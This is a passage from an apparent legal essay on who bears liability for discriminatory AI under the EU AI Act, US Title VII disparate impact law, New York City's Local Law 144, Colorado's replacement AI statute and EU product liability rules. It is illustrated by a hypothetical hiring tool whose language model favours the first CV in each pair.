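Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk duties for Annex III uses, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The documentation rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

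The high-risk rules also exempt some older systems. They will cover a hiring tool put on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly or public authorities are meant to use it. A provider with a badly designed tool may therefore have a reason not to change the design.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments left those demands mostly unchanged.

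The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amended Act extends this permission, under strict conditions, to deployers and to other kinds of system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives as one reason that biases "could also result from the actions of the deployers". The new article makes it easier to look for bias outside the training data but does not require anyone to do so.

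The other change is a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban can cover a system not built for this purpose if its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban doesn't concern disparities between groups, but it shows how a law can mention architecture without treating any architecture as bad in itself, by linking it to what the finished system will foreseeably do.

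### Disparate impact

American discrimination law mostly starts from results. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a practice that has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it to. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case has three steps:

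1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a group that the law protects.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by showing that it refused to adopt an available alternative that serves its needs with less impact.

For the first step, federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb. If one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

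Under the statute, claimants normally have to identify the practice that caused the disparity. But if they can show that the parts of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", they may challenge the whole process as one practice. Someone rejected by a neural network might therefore not have to prove whether its data or its design was at fault.

The third step, the less discriminatory alternative test, can apply to the choice of model. Suppose a screening network passes 60% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.67. Another network predicts job performance equally well and passes 55% of men and 50% of women, a ratio of 0.91. Such alternatives are plausible because many equally accurate models can exist for one task. The second network might have different layers or only a different random seed, and the test applies in either case. A claimant can therefore win because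 of an architecture's effects without persuading a court that the architecture is biased.

In practice, it is difficult for a claimant to show that the better model exists and that the employer could have used it, because this may require the training data and a lot of computing. An employer who bought the tool cannot retrain it, so the alternative may be a competitor's product. Employers also have to be careful about choosing by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results, without strong evidence that it would otherwise have faced disparate impact liability. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling limits a developer who compares several models before using any of them.

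The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws.

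No reported judgment appears to have depended on a network's architecture, as distinct from its inputs, data or use. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs sued the company whose software screened his applications. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 she let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, or why it might. The student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million in 2025 to settle with Massachusetts, which had objected partly to its use of one input feature, the average loan default rate at an applicant's college.

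### New York's ratios and Colorado's notices

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to measure outcomes but sets no standard for them. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen people for jobs must have an independent auditor test it every year. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

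impact ratio = selection rate for the category / selection rate for the most selected category

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each category scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates, but may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5. The law sets no requirements for architecture, and its ratios cannot show what caused a gap. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found only one.

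Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and would have mandated annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the new version imposes no duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, although existing discrimination law still applies.

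The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations, but they don't have to describe the model's architecture. Deployers must notify people that they use such technology and, after an unfavourable decision, explain its role. People can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, where that is commercially reasonable. Developers who use a system only for research are exempt if it plays no part in real decisions of this kind.

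Colorado's new duties begin when an AI system affects a real decision, but they mostly concern notices and records, and the state dropped the duty most directly about discriminatory outcomes. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the change as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

Under the law, if someone wins a discrimination suit over such a decision, the court must decide what share of the fault belongs to the developer and what share to the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, marketed or configured it. A contract cannot shift either side's liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other. A court can compare how carelessly each company behaved even if there is no natural way to divide a gap between data and design.

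Colorado's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay Colorado's law. The state's detailed rules were still a draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve more months. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

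### When a design is defective

Courts have applied product liability law to designs for decades. A ladder with one badly welded rung has a manufacturing defect. If every ladder of that type tips over because its feet are too close together, the design is defective. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether the product was unreasonably dangerous without it.

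The clinic's network fits this test well. Suppose a company sold the version with no hidden layer, and ten sick patients in group B went untreated. The patients could point to the version with one hidden layer, which makes no errors on the same records, so the company could hardly blame the data.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes a similar claim possible in Europe. It covers software, including AI systems, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its design and technical features. A claimant can therefore challenge a model's design as well as its data. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

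The directive compensates people for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. Under its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so an injured patient might win a claim but a rejected job applicant could not. The preamble also excludes "the mere source code of software" from what counts as a product. A researcher who publishes code for a new network, without trained weights and outside any business, is therefore very unlikely to face a claim.

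American courts have begun to examine the design of AI products, but not the architecture of the neural networks inside them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims that the app was defectively designed, for example because it failed to check users' ages, to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the design was defective.

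### A hiring tool that prefers the first candidate

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose language model. The tool compares two CVs at a time, and when the candidates are equally good, it picks the first 63.5% of the time, the rate Rozado found across 22 models. An employer enters CVs in alphabetical order by surname, and every surname in one ethnic group comes before every surname in another. When equally good candidates from the two groups are compared, the one from the later group wins 36.5% of the time.

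New York's impact ratio would be 36.5 / 63.5, or 0.57, far below four fifths. If surnames separated the groups only partly, so that the early group came first in 70% of pairs, the ratio would be 44.6 / 55.4, or just over 0.80, and the same tool would narrowly pass the four-fifths test. Pooling data could also hide the problem. The city lets an employer rely on an audit that combines several employers' records, but an employer that has used the tool must contribute its own. If nine employers shuffled their lists and one did not, and all made the same number of comparisons, the combined ratio would be about 0.95.

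Under Title VII, the employer would struggle to explain how alphabetical order relates to the job. The claimant could easily propose shuffling the list as an alternative, since that needs no new model. The vendor might also be liable if a court followed the reasoning in *Mobley*. If the employer already shuffled the list, there would be no disparate impact case.

The AI Act's high-risk rules, once they apply, would place most of the duties on the vendor. The tool falls under Annex III because it evaluates candidates. The vendor would have to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them through design, for example by making the tool read each pair in both orders. If the vendor's instructions told employers to shuffle their lists, an employer who ignored them would breach its own duty to follow instructions. Without such an instruction, it is less clear whether the employer would breach any duty.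 An employer who controls the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative, but an alphabetical list of every applicant seems to satisfy that.

European employers cannot wait for December 2027, because EU equality law already prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Using this tool with alphabetical order may well qualify as indirect discrimination.

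In Colorado, the vendor must disclose the limitations it knows about, which gives it little reason to run a test that might reveal one. A court would probably assign most of the fault to the employer if the vendor had warned employers about list order and this employer ignored the warning, but the vendor's share would rise if it had recommended alphabetical lists.

| Law | Company that trained the model | Vendor of the hiring tool | Employer |
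|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Must document the model | Must find and reduce risks, from December 2027 | Must follow instructions and monitor, from December 2027 |
| EU equality law | Unlikely to be liable | Unlikely to be liable | Liable unless it can justify the practice |
| Title VII | Unlikely to be liable | Possibly liable as an agent | Liable if the claimant proves the case |
| Local Law 144 | No duty | No duty unless it also acts as an employment agency | Must commission an audit, publish a summary and notify candidates |
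| Colorado, from January 2027 | Normally liable only if it meant the model for such decisions | Must disclose known limitations; may share fault | Must notify candidates and offer review; may share fault |
| EU product liability | Not liable for a lost job | Not liable for a lost job | Not liable for a lost job |

The inventors of the causal mask have no column because they would not be answerable under any of these laws. There may also be no separate vendor. If a manager pastes the CVs into a general chatbot, the employer has arguably turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. Under the AI Act, the employer would then count as the system's provider and have all of a provider's duties.

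### Rules for uses and duties further upstream

There is a good case for regulating uses. Harm can be measured where a system is used, and it often depends on choices that a designer cannot know about, such as how an employer sorts a list. Restricting causal masks would also affect translation, coding and every other use of language models. Regulators would not know which designs to forbid, since experiments have found no family of networks that is reliably fairer than the others.

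The case for placing duties on the companies that train models is that those closest to the harm, like the Ontario college, often cannot remove its cause. Employers can shuffle a list, but only if they know that order matters. The company that trained the model could test for this once, which is less wasteful than thousands of employers discovering it separately.

Rules based on uses can also miss a disparity. Bengali speakers may pay several times as much as English speakers to have the same text processed, but selling access to a language model isn't a use listed in Annex III. Bengali speakers might claim indirect discrimination, since EU law on racial equality covers access to goods and services. The company would probably reply that the extra tokens cost more to process, and a court would have to decide whether choosing that tokeniser was justified.

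These arguments are compatible if model companies' duty is to report what their models do. The AI Act already makes these companies disclose their architecture to the businesses that build on their models, but a hiring vendor would learn more from how often the model changes its answer when two CVs swap places. Article 25 comes closer to requiring this kind of information. When someone turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must pass on "known limitations and failure modes". But the provider can avoid that duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.
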